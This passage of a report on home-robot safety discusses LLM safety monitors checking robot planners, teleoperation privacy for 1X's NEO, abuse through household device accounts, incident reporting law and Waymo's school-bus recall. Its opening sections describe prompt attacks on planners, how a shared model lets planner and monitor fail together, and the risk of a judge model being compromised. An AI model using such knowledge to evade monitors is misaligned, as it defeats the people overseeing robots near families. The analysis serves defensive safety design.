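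Under the strongest attack, RoboGuard cut unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%, so it missed about one in 40 of the planner's failures. It caught the rest even though planner and monitor both used GPT-4o, probably because the attacker's text reached only the planner. When the researchers asked for harmful behaviour plainly, without an attack, the planner went wrong in 1.3% of trials and unsafe plans got past the monitor in 0.2%, or roughly one in seven of the planner's failures. These cases are too few to prove much, but one would expect a shared model to matter more for ordinary mistakes than for attacks, because a gap in GPT-4o's knowledge, such as the fact that steam from a kettle can scald, would affect both planner and monitor.

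Buying the monitor from another company may not solve this. In one ASIMOV-2.0 image, a robot with a simple clamp had to grasp an object without letting it swing round and slip out. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, from three competing companies, all chose an unsafe place to hold it. This is only one image, but companies train their models on similar kinds of text and images, so the models are likely to share some gaps.

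Shared sensors are a simpler problem and probably a more serious one at home. If the camera cannot pick up a glass table, no model that relies on the camera can detect it. A pressure-sensitive bumper would detect the table by touch, and a heat sensor can detect a hot hob that looks cold on camera.

When one company makes both the planner and the monitor, the two can also fail together. Engineers who never considered a crawling baby will leave it out of both the planner's training and the monitor's rules, and one faulty update can break both. Gemini Robotics ER 2 uses the same model to plan the robot's work and watch for people nearby, which may be convenient for developers but can't count as two layers of oversight.

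### Who checks the monitor

Automated monitoring is useful mostly because it reduces the number of workers needed. Suppose 10,000 home robots each work two hours a day and need a check every ten seconds, or 7.2 million checks a day in total. At five seconds per check, people would need 10,000 hours a day, which is 1,250 workers on eight-hour shifts. If software refers only one check in 10,000 to a person, 720 cases remain. At two minutes each, three workers can handle them.

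The objection is that somebody must now judge whether the software passes on the right cases. An owner who could not supervise the robot is unlikely to be able to supervise the program monitoring it, and a third program to check the second would need supervision too. Those three workers will also never see a hazard that the monitor missed.

The objection is correct, but the new job can be much easier. People can test a monitor in a laboratory, without time pressure or a toddler in danger, and one thorough test covers every home that uses the same version. For a speed cap, they can test nearly everything that matters. For a formal checker, they can trust the logic and concentrate on the rules and the map. The worry is most serious for a language model acting as judge, because nobody can list what it will get wrong, and Sermanet and colleagues accept that an attacker could compromise it too.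 Such a judge should be able to block an action but never to lift a physical limit.

A crashed monitor can also look the same as one that has found nothing wrong, so the robot should treat silence from the monitor like a lost connection and go to its safe state.

### The work left for people

Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review and edit generated rules before any robot uses them. This is unrealistic for their most successful set, which is 297,982 characters long. At six characters a word, that is about 50,000 words, or over three hours of reading. The 32-rule set would take about eight minutes to read and scored only two points lower on average. A maker could employ specialists to review the long version, then show households short examples of what the robot will and won't do, such as "I will not carry a knife into the nursery".

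People also need to sample the decisions the monitor made by itself, especially the plans it allowed. Suppose 10,000 allowed plans include ten dangerous ones. A random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of containing at least one of them. Now suppose reviewers first pick out 500 plans involving heat, blades or children, and that group includes eight of the ten. A random sample of 300 from the group should contain about five dangerous plans. Reviewers should still draw some plans at random from the full set, because their list will leave out dangers that nobody expected.

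Finally, people must decide the cases that the monitor refers to them when it cannot determine whether the robot should act, ask or refuse. This is suitable only when the robot can wait safely. The reviewer should see the plan, the rule in question and the sensor readings as well as the monitor's explanation, which may be wrong in the same way as its decision. If a robot repeatedly requests permission to cut a banana, the reviewer should correct the rule instead of approving each request.

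A corrected rule will reach thousands of homes, so the maker should first test it on old cases and new staged hazards. Some of these tests should come right after a restart. Sun, Liu and Weng tested seven models on text-based tasks in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) and found that all were least safe at the start of a session, before doing any ordinary work.

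## Privacy and authority inside the household

A remote worker judging whether a robot's plan is safe needs to see what the robot sees, and in a home that includes the people who live there. A camera view wide enough to show a toddler behind the table also shows the bank statement lying on it, so supervising the robot more closely can reduce the household's privacy. In BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, defenders of remote-controlled robots reply that people already give up privacy when they let in a cleaner or a plumber. But a plumber leaves after an hour and normally records nothing, whereas the robot stays in the home with its cameras and microphones.

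### NEO's remote sessions

Owners of 1X's NEO robot can schedule a remote session, which the company calls Expert Mode, for any chore the robot doesn't know (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025, *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today*). The remote worker is a 1X employee in the United States, according to Smartmania, and can connect only after the owner has set a time and then let them in by voice or phone. Through a headset, the worker sees the home from about the eye height of an adult. BGR reports that they also hear what the robot's microphones pick up, and that the owner can end the session at any time. While the worker is connected, the light rings the robot has in place of ears turn blue.

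1X also promises to blur people in the worker's view and to keep the robot out of rooms the owner marks as forbidden. Smartmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it. Blurring doesn't disguise voices either, so the worker may overhear a call to a doctor.

Accounts differ on how much of a person the robot blurs. The Robot Report mentions blurring faces, while Smartmania describes blurring people in general. The extent of the blurring matters for safety because a worker moving a robot's hand near a child has to see the child's fingers.

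Requiring permission also creates a safety risk. If a worker can connect only by invitation, nobody at the company can check on a robot that has failed to detect its own fault. A robot that gets stuck on the stairs while its owner is in a meeting has to wait until the meeting ends. Tau's technicians can respond sooner because they watch their cleaning robots as they work, but this means a stranger is watching the household throughout. As a compromise, the owner could agree in advance to emergency connections only when the robot has fallen or cannot move, with the light on and a message sent to every adult in the home.

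The number of strangers who see a home also depends on how the company organises its staff. Suppose 10,000 households each book two half-hour sessions a week. That makes 10,000 hours of work, enough for 250 people working 40 hours each. If the company assigns sessions at random, a household with 104 sessions a year can expect to meet

250 × (1 − (249/250)¹⁰⁴) ≈ 85

different workers. Giving each household a fixed team of five would reduce this to five, and they would get to know the house. But small teams lose most of the benefit of a shared pool, so households would wait longer when several of them wanted help at once.

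### Recordings that teach the robot

Each remote session helps train the AI model that runs NEO. Smartmania reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy the robot in 2026 expect to supply data from their homes. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that he treats privacy as a sliding scale, where the robot can work better the more data owners give up.

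However, 1X says that the robot works without data sharing and that owners can opt out at any time. In a Q&A quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), the company also says that it doesn't sell the data or use it to build customer profiles.

Opting out late may achieve little. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer who used to head the internet bureau of the New York Attorney General's Office, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". Even if the company deletes a video of a kitchen, it can't easily remove what the model learned from it. The household therefore needs to decide before the first session whether to allow training on its data, and "no" would be the safer default.

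TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data in their homes, and 870 people answered. Only 48 were happy with it, while 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy. The largest group, 409 people, were unsure but liked the idea of a robot housekeeper. The poll suggests that many potential customers would want to read the terms before buying, though it doesn't measure public opinion because the respondents chose to take part.

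### What the contract covers

People who paid the $200 deposit for 1X's robot accepted two documents that contain almost nothing about privacy or authority in the home. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) don't mention remote sessions. They describe all product information on the website as a general illustration, not a warranty, and limit the company's liability to the deposit amount, as far as the law allows. Customers don't see the Terms of Sale, which may contain more, until they buy the robot.

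The other document, 1X's *Privacy Policy* (October 2025), covers names, payments, cookies and other data from the website. It has no provisions on the robot's cameras, remote sessions or training recordings, and it sets no fixed period for keeping data. It also says that 1X doesn't knowingly collect personal information from children, which is normal for an online shop, but a robot in a family kitchen will film children every day. 1X needs a separate policy for the robot, and buyers should see it before they pay the remaining $19,800.

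Such a policy should cover requests from the police and the courts. McGee warns that data people think of as private may be subject to a subpoena or search warrant. The simplest protection is for the company not to keep recordings, because it can't hand over a video it has deleted. But deletion would also remove evidence the family might need after an accident.

The protections described in interviews and on product pages are therefore promises. A household can test some of them for itself.

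| 1X's promise | What a household can check |
|---|---|
| Workers connect only when invited | Whether the robot asks before a booked session, but not whether anyone ever connects secretly |
| The ear lights show that a worker is connected | Whether the lights come on during a booked session |
| The robot blurs people | Nothing, unless the household can see the worker's screen |
| The robot stays out of forbidden rooms | Whether it enters them during normal use |
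| No training on the data of people who opt out | Nothing |
| No profiles and no sale of data | Nothing |

An independent laboratory could check the rest by inspecting the video that leaves the robot and how the company handles it. 1X could also let the household watch a copy of the worker's screen during a session. This would show whether the blurring works, but it would give the account holder another way to watch the rest of the family.

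### Leaks and intrusions

Earlier robots exposed people's homes in three ways, and no single protection would have prevented all three. In one case, which came to light in 2022, images from Roomba tests leaked through the temporary workers in Venezuela who labelled them. One showed a woman on the toilet, Smartmania reports. iRobot and the company that arranged the labelling both said that sharing the images broke their contracts, but the contracts didn't stop strangers from seeing her. A warning light on the robot wouldn't have helped either, because the workers saw the images after they were taken.

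In 2024, intruders took control of Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. Only a few cases became public, mainly through Australia's ABC News. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused from other accounts and promised a software update. Security researchers had separately warned about weaknesses in its robots. Owners could have protected themselves against stolen passwords by choosing new ones, but they could not fix weaknesses in the robots themselves.

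Reports in February 2026 described a larger security flaw in DJI's Romo robot vacuums. A man trying to control his own Romo found that he could access thousands of other people's vacuums, including their cameras. DJI's servers had apparently failed to check which robots belonged to him, a fault that owners could not have prevented. DJI said it fixed the problem with updates that month.

An intruder could do more with a humanoid than with a vacuum, because a humanoid has hands that can open drawers and doors. Some driverless-vehicle companies avoid this danger by leaving out remote driving, but NEO's maker advertises remote control as a feature. A maker can still reduce the risk by having the robot itself refuse any remote movement until someone in the home has pressed a physical button. With nobody home, however, the owner could no longer let a remote worker use the robot to fold the laundry.

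### The account holder and everyone else

1X's pre-order terms are an agreement with only the person who placed the order. According to 1X's product page, the owner can manage chores and monitor the robot through an app, and can steer it from anywhere in the world with a phone and a headset. The person watching through the robot's cameras may therefore be a husband on a business trip instead of a company employee. The same light should alert the rest of the family in both cases, with a different colour for each.

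Research on connected homes suggests that whoever sets up the devices tends to end up supervising them. In *Who's In Control?* (2019), Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner studied 18 people in shared smart homes and found that the person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and repairing them. Other residents raised few privacy concerns, but most participants had brought in the devices themselves, so the study may have missed complaints from people who hadn't.

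Children can't meaningfully consent to being recorded for training, and a teenager may object to a recording that a parent has accepted. Jang and colleagues advertise a memory that lets NEO recall earlier conversations. If everyone in the household shares that memory, a father asking about the shopping list might learn that his daughter asked about a pregnancy test. Keeping a separate memory for each person would prevent this, but the robot would have to recognise faces or voices, and so store more data about everyone.

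Guests don't have the app and may not know what a blue light means. A cleaner or nanny may understand it but be afraid to object because the account holder is also their employer. Parents have a fair reason to check on a baby's safety, but they don't need to record the nanny's lunch break to do that. A household should tell workers about the robot before they accept the job and keep it out of the room where they take their breaks.

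### Feeling in control

A company's involvement may weaken an owner's sense of control more than the robot's independence does. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, 18 of them women. Participants watched a short video of a wheeled household robot, read descriptions of four versions of it, and answered six questions about their sense of agency with each version. Sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and fitted a statistical model to them.

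| Version of the robot | Sense of agency in the model |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| It works by itself after learning from the user | 2.5 |
| It works by itself, as its maker programmed it | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |
| The same, if the user trusts the professional | 2.6 |

When a professional takes the controls, the user's rating falls by about two points, from 3.4 to 1.4, but it is 1.25 points higher if the user expresses trust. The researchers identified trust from people's written comments, so they did not show that a company could raise the rating by earning more trust. They also told participants that the professional could log in whenever the robot was on. NEO's sessions require an appointment and permission, so the rating might fall less for NEO.

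Participants' preferences depended on the task. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly favoured the two versions of the robot that work by themselves. More than a third raised concerns about security or trust, for instance that a stranger might see their parcels and address. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, participants overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves, and they ranked last the version that its maker had programmed.

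That preference is understandable but may not be the safest choice. A parent steering the robot from an office sees the same delayed picture as a company worker and probably has much less practice. A high rating isn't evidence of good supervision, because someone can feel in control and still be unable to prevent an accident. For the snack, it might work better if the parent chose the ingredients in advance and the robot did the movements.

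The survey also shows how easily the absent relative's wishes can become the only ones that count. In one scenario, the robot plays board games with the participant's ill mother while the participant is out of town. Yang and colleagues asked participants how much control they wanted, and the most common first choice was to steer the robot personally. The mother, who would be playing with the robot, might prefer that nobody watched. Some participants also said that having decided to buy the robot would increase their sense of agency, but the mother would not have that added agency if someone else had bought it.

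People under care may depend on the robot for meals or medicine, so they have more to lose than most residents if it is removed. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they accept the cameras. A carer can make the choice fairer by offering the same help without remote viewing, such as a human visit for bathing, and by asking again as the person's condition changes.

### When a resident is the danger

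For someone with an abusive partner, the person authorised to supervise the home's devices may be the threat. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed et al., 2018), a study of technology-enabled partner abuse involving 39 survivors and 50 professionals who support them, found that many abusers needed no technical skill because they used ordinary accounts and controls they could already access. The study covered digital technology generally, including phones and social media, but the finding also applies to connected homes. Someone who knows the password can turn the heating off in January, lock a door from another city or look through the robot's camera, and a record of these actions will show only normal use.

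Strong passwords protect the household from outsiders, but they also protect an abuser's control if the account is in that person's name. Switching off the router may not disconnect a robot such as NEO, because its maker, 1X, lists 5G as well as Wi-Fi. A home robot should therefore have a physical switch that blocks all remote access, and any adult resident should be able to see who has access and when they last used it.

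Removing an abusive partner's access can be dangerous, because the partner will notice and may become violent. A notification such as "Anna has removed you" may put Anna at risk within minutes. Makers should work with domestic violence services on procedures for removing access, and the survivor should be able to get advice before any access changes. The company also needs staff who can transfer control of a home's devices when the account holder has moved out. These staff should verify each request, because an abuser could use the same procedure to take control of the devices in someone else's home.

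### What each protection costs

Processing the pictures on the robot keeps them from reaching the company. 1X says the computer inside NEO handles perception, reasoning and safety functions without heavy use of the cloud. But Smartmania reports that the robot still sends some sensor data to the company's servers to complete chores, though the servers aren't supposed to store it. The smaller models that fit on a robot also tend to be worse at recognising danger, according to the ASIMOV-2.0 tests.

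Replacing the remote worker with software can also make chores slow. In January 2026, 1X presented a model that first generates a short video of a task and then turns it into movements. It needed 12 seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement, so a chore with ten minutes of movement would require 24 minutes of computing. For laundry in an empty house, the privacy may be worth the delay.

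When a remote worker is necessary, the robot can send a less detailed picture. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred remote operators to see filtered video. NEO's cameras have 8.85 megapixels each. If the image is square and spreads evenly over 180 degrees, it has about

√8,850,000 / 180 ≈ 16.5 pixels per degree

The table shows how many pixels some objects would cover from half a metre away, and how many pixels would be left if the robot sent images at a quarter of the resolution in each direction.

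| Object | Full picture | Reduced picture |
|---|---|---|
| Printed letter, 3 mm high | 6 pixels | 1 pixel |
| Pill, 8 mm wide | 15 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Mug, 80 mm wide | 151 pixels | 38 pixels |

The reduced picture hides the text of a bank statement and still lets the worker pick up the mug. But a pill on the carpet shrinks to four pixels, and the worker could easily mistake it for a crumb and leave it where a toddler might eat it. The robot could send full detail only for a small area around its hand and record each time the worker asks to see more. The worker would then have to stop and ask whenever something farther away looked odd.

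A recording light costs almost nothing, but people can overlook or misunderstand it. According to 1X's product page, the ear rings also show the battery level and whether the robot is paying attention, so a visitor has several meanings to learn. A spoken announcement, such as "A 1X worker can now see and hear you", is clearer and reaches people with poor sight, though it could also wake a baby. The light should come on only when video leaves the robot. A robot that moves around needs its cameras all the time, so a light tied to the cameras would never go out.

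Permissions are harder to settle. With one shared account, anybody can act quickly, but nobody can tell who unlocked the door, and a partner who moves out may keep the password. Separate accounts solve both problems and take more work to maintain. The household also has to decide who can veto a remote session. If four residents each agree nine times out of ten, independently of one another, all four will agree to only

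0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

of sessions. A more workable rule is to let one adult book the session and let anyone else keep the robot out of the room they are in.

A stop control that anyone present can use can seriously harm a person who relies on the robot, because an abusive carer could use it to withhold medicine. Stopping the robot should therefore leave emergency calls working, and if the robot misses a dose, it should alert a contact the person has chosen.

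People also need a way to stop a remote worker from watching without stopping everything else. If someone ends a session while the worker is using the robot to carry a hot dish, the video should cut off immediately and the robot should put the dish down on its own, as it would if the connection dropped.

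## Recording failures and finding patterns across homes

Suppose a software fault makes a home robot spill something hot once in every 10,000 hours of use. A family that uses its robot for three hours a day would see this about once in nine years, and if the robot spilled soup on the way to the table, they would probably blame the rug. In any one year, fewer than six families in 1,000 would see it happen twice. But among 10,000 such households, it would happen three times a day on average.

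To notice the pattern, an organisation has to collect and compare reports from many homes, and each robot has to keep a log of what happened. The organisation also needs to know how many hours people use the robots, since 30 spills in 10,000 hours are far more alarming than 30 in 10 million. A public authority must also be able to order a repair, because a maker may prefer to treat each spill as a separate complaint.

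### What the robot should record

A useful log lets an investigator work out which part of the system failed. For the soup, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Bring the soup to the table", spoken in the kitchen at 18:02 |
| Sensor summary | One adult 2.1 metres away, floor clear |
| Planned action | Walk 4 metres at 0.6 m/s, holding a bowl |
| Monitor's verdict | Allowed |
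| Human input | Someone said "stop" at 18:03:10 |
| Software version | Planner 4.2, monitor 1.9 |

If a toddler was standing beside the adult, the robot's perception failed, because the summary leaves the child out. If the summary had included the toddler and the monitor still allowed the plan, the monitor's rules would need correcting. The software version shows whether the spills began with an update. The log should also record how the robot moved, because it can stumble even when the plan is good.

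A sensor summary repeats the robot's mistakes, so an investigator needs some evidence from outside the summary. In the Austin school-bus case, investigators could compare video with the question the car sent to a remote worker and the worker's wrong answer. The NTSB notes that the bus had several outside cameras, including some that film drivers who ignore its stop arms. A kitchen has no such cameras unless the family installs one, so the best substitute is the robot's own raw video.

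That video is also the most private data the robot stores. One compromise is to keep the written log for a month but overwrite the video every ten minutes. If the robot falls, hits something or receives a stop command, it saves the minutes around the event, and the household decides whether to release them. The written log needs little storage. At one kilobyte every five seconds, three hours of work produce about 2 megabytes of text, compared with nearly 7 gigabytes of video at 5 megabits per second.

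Even the text reveals when people are home and what they ask for, which an abusive partner could exploit. The maker doesn't need those details to find most patterns. It can collect the number of falls, hard stops and spills for each software version, along with the hours of use, and ask for a full log only when it investigates an accident. The household should have its own copy of the log, because the maker may later dispute what happened.

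### Who has to report, and to whom

No reporting duty in force in December 2026 was designed for home robots. The reporting duty that produces the most public information covers cars. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies it names to report crashes on public roads if automated driving was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

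NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, gives a company five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed. Most less serious self-driving crashes must be reported by the 15th of the following month. Deadlines are counted from when the company hears of an alleged crash, even if it has not verified the facts, and a late or false report can cost it up to $27,874 a day.

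NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to withhold the automation version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. These details are among the most useful for finding patterns.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a car that stops a hand's width from a child does not generate a report. When NHTSA sought to renew the scheme, several organisations and individuals proposed changes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because they would mean more work for companies. It also declined to collect total mileage, because it uses the reports as an early warning rather than to rank companies, and it can ask for mileage once it investigates. It argued that independent checks would delay the reports. These are fair reasons for a scheme that already expects 9,574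 reports a year at about two hours each. But leaving out near misses means that dangerous behaviour can go on for weeks without producing a report if nothing is hit.

US law places a different duty on companies that make, import, distribute or sell home robots. They must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about any defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, even if no one has been hurt. They have 24 hours to report once they have reportable information, but if they are unsure whether it qualifies, they can normally investigate for up to ten working days first. A near miss in a kitchen could therefore count if the company hears about it and recognises a defect. But the law generally stops the agency from publishing these reports, or even a list of them, so an owner whose robot has dropped a kettle can't use them to find out whether other families' robots have done the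 same.

EU product-safety law similarly requires a maker to tell national authorities immediately when it has reason to believe its product is dangerous. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, the maker must also report without undue delay any accident in which the product killed someone or seriously harmed their health. The EU's public Safety Gate website lists dangerous products, but not every accident report behind them.

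The newest duty, which began on 11 September 2026, requires makers of connected products sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and security flaws that attackers are already exploiting. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms the start date. Makers report through a single online platform, which opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). The law allows 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification, with a final report later, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission explains that, in exceptional cases, the national team that receives a report may delay passing it to other countries' teams.

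| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Public? | Would a near miss in a home appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on automated driving | Companies named by NHTSA | 5 days if serious, otherwise usually the next month | Yes, partly redacted | No |
| US consumer products | Makers, importers, distributors, retailers | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation | Usually not | Only if the company sees a reportable hazard in it |
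| EU dangerous products | Mainly makers | Immediately, or without undue delay for an accident | Dangerous products yes, accident reports usually not | Only if it convinces the maker that the product is dangerous |
| EU connected products | Makers | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Not automatically | Only if it involves a reportable security problem |

The last duty would probably apply if an intruder used a software flaw to break into a vacuum and shout through its speaker. The duty begins when someone exploits a flaw maliciously. The flaw in DJI's vacuums might not have triggered it, because the man who found the flaw meant no harm. The duty does not cover a robot that nearly scalds a child because its planner made a mistake.

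### How the school-bus fault came to light

Waymo's school bus recall shows how these pieces work together and what happens when one is missing. The company explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

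The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault happened on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then carried on. Nobody issued a citation, but Waymo detected it through its own monitoring. Another Waymo car made the news for an incident in Atlanta on the same date, when it stopped for a bus, then drove round the front of it near children who were getting off.

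NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), the document that opened it, lists one report of the problem from the media and none from the manufacturer. The standing order did not require a report because the car had not hit anything. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica the following January, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

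One news story was enough for NHTSA to act because the agency knew Waymo was driving about two million miles a week and reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already. It was right, as the Austin school district eventually documented 19. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were catching buses. Koopman says that Waymo refused, and that the reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta somebody had to witness an incident.

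Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events across the fleet. The company decided on a fix on 30 October and had installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event and before the formal recall in December.

Using pooled data, Waymo found a common cause behind scattered events, and NHTSA inferred a pattern from a single event. No passenger or bus driver could have done either. A home-robot maker could find common causes in the same way if its robots send back counts of failures. An authority would struggle to infer a pattern from one event, because the public would have no equivalent of the bus cameras and no published figure for hours of use.

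### What the repair did not fix

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of Austin's 19 incidents came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the school district about its software updates. Those five incidents don't prove that the update failed, because the cars received it gradually over the next 12 days and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. The violations of 12 and 14 January 2026 are stronger evidence, because they happened after all the cars had received the update.

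The update stopped cars from putting a bus's progress ahead of staying still. It could not guarantee that a remote worker would answer correctly, and a worker gave a wrong answer just before the violation on 12 January. Both faults create the same danger for children crossing the road. A regulator that checks only whether the company has fixed the original cause may therefore close a case while the danger continues. It should also count how often the dangerous behaviour still happens, whatever the cause.

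Koopman counts two failed fixes and asks why anyone should believe the next announcement of success. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. After the November update, Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than people in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The two claims cover different periods, and testing either would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars and the human drivers encountered.

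Total mileage can't replace that count. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault between 25 September and 14 November. At two million miles a week, that is about one per 1.2 million miles, a misleadingly low rate because hardly any of those miles were near a stopped school bus. For the soup-spilling robot, the rate should be spills divided by the number of times it carried something hot.

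In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the agency acted because "a majority of incidents" came after the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives 19 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta. If these are the same 19 as in the district's letter, at most 11 of the 25 could have followed the repair. That is less than a majority, so NHTSA must know of incidents missing from the press counts.

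Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Repairing every machine at once

Waymo's recall required no letters or garage visits because the company owns its cars and updates them remotely. Waymo has issued recalls repeatedly, including one in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Every affected car already had an interim remedy when Waymo filed that recall. Another followed in July, for cars that could drive into motorway construction zones at speed. A robot maker could use a similar interim remedy by blocking its robots from carrying hot liquids while engineers look for the cause of the spills.

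Some owners, however, switch their robots off for months or never connect them to the internet, so the robots can miss safety updates. If 3% of 10,000 robots miss an update, 300 still have the fault it fixes. A robot that has been off for months should check for safety updates before its next chore, and the maker should be able to tell the authority how many robots have not received the repair.

Updates can also cause the problem, as Waymo's August release did. Makers limit this risk by trying new software on a few machines first, but a small trial reveals only common faults. If a fault causes one spill in every 10,000 hours of use, a hundred robots working three hours a day would take 33 days on average to produce the first one, so a week without a spill would be little evidence that the fault is absent.

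### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose injuries happen at random at a steady rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is

e^(−r × n)

A clean record becomes convincing when it would be unlikely for a dangerous robot. Setting the chance at 5% gives

r × n = ln(20) ≈ 3

so, with no injuries in n hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a record that clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

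To show that a robot injures people less than once per 10 million hours, its maker needs 30 million hours without an injury. With 10,000 robots working three hours a day, that takes

30,000,000 / (10,000 × 3) = 1,000 days

A single household using a robot for about three hours a day would need about 27,000 years to show that it meets a target of one injury per 10 million hours. The target isn't especially strict, since a million robots used this much would still hurt about 110 people a year.

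In practice, the wait is usually longer. If one injury occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours, or nearly 1,600 days. If families report only half of all injuries, it takes 60 million hours without a reported injury to show the same thing.

Software updates are a bigger obstacle, because the calculation assumes that the robot stays the same. Koopman argues that if Waymo's school-bus failures were new in autumn 2025, the many miles driven before then were on different software and did not predict how the cars would behave. Waymo's filing indicates that the fault was new. A maker that updates 10,000 robots every 30 days collects only 900,000 hours on each version, which can show at most that injuries are rarer than one per 300,000 hours. It can count earlier hours only if it has good evidence that the update didn't affect safety, and Waymo's August release shows how a change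 to one function can disturb another.

The same rule helps to assess Waymo's reply to the new inquiry. There were roughly 100 school days from April to early November, excluding the summer holiday. With no citations in that time, the upper bound is 3 per 100 school days, compared with about 33 per 100 the previous autumn (12 citations in some 36 school days). If cameras and police were watching as closely as before, this is a substantial improvement, with citations falling at least tenfold. But citations count only the violations that somebody records, and the first known event did not lead to a citation.

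### Learning from near misses

Near misses happen much more often than injuries, so they reveal a change sooner. They need a definition that a robot can count, such as braking hard with a person less than 20 centimetres away. Suppose this happens once in 10,000 hours, and that one near miss in 1,000 would have ended in an injury. In a month, 10,000 robots would then produce about 90 near misses and 0.09 injuries. If an update cut the near misses to 45, the drop would be almost four times the size of ordinary random variation:

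(90 − 45) / √(90 + 45) ≈ 3.9

The maker would know within a month that something had changed, long before injuries could show it.

It would not know that the robot had become safer, because an update that stopped the robot from detecting people would also stop it from braking for them, and the count would fall to zero. The one-in-1,000 ratio can also change, and it can be measured only from actual injuries.

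Random audits are mainly meant to find failures that the robot did not record. Reviewers check a sample of chores whether or not the robot flagged a problem. If they examine 3,000 chores and find no unrecorded near misses, the statistical "rule of three" gives about 95% confidence that such cases occur in fewer than one chore in 1,000. At two minutes per chore, the review takes 100 hours. The audit would expose a robot that had stopped noticing people, but it would probably miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours, since 3,000 chores of 20 minutes amount to only 1,000 hours. Reviewers also need video from households that have agreed to share it, and these may have tidier homes or fewer children than the rest.

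Comparing two sources gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the robots' logs flag 60 near misses in a group of homes and the families report 30, of which 20 are also in the logs. The logs caught two-thirds of the families' cases. If they catch two-thirds of all cases, the true total is

60 / (2/3) = 90

Together the two sources found 70, so about 20 appeared in neither. The real number is probably higher, because both sources can easily miss a quiet failure in an empty room. NHTSA could compare Waymo's own monitoring with the cameras on Austin's buses in the same way.

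Engineers can also focus testing on the dangerous moments. If nearly all injuries happen in the 1% of hours when a child is within reach, testing for 300,000 of those hours would provide about as much evidence about injuries as 30 million ordinary hours. A hundred test robots working 20 hours a day around moving child-sized dummies would complete those tests in 150 days, compared with 1,000 days for the fleet. However, the tests would miss any behavior that engineers didn't think to give the dummies, such as hiding behind a sofa.

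NHTSA's objection about workload would apply to home robots if makers had to file a form for every near miss. At this rate, 10,000 robots would generate about 1,095 forms a year, which at two hours each is slightly more than one full-time job. Forms for a million robots would take over a hundred people. Makers could instead report a monthly total for each software version, along with the hours of use. This would take almost no work and would not identify any household. The maker would write a full report only when the rate rose or an audit found something missing from the total.

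## Standards and laws for robots and connected homes

Rules that apply before sale can keep a dangerous robot off the market, whereas a count of near misses can expose it only after families have bought it. A law binds every maker that sells in a country, but a technical standard, a document that engineers, companies and officials agree on, is usually voluntary. In the EU, if a maker follows a standard that the European Commission has formally recognised for a law, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

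As of December 2026, standards and laws for robots and connected homes cover batteries, passwords and finger-crushing hazards in much more detail than the role of the person who is supposed to supervise the robot.

### Standards for robots

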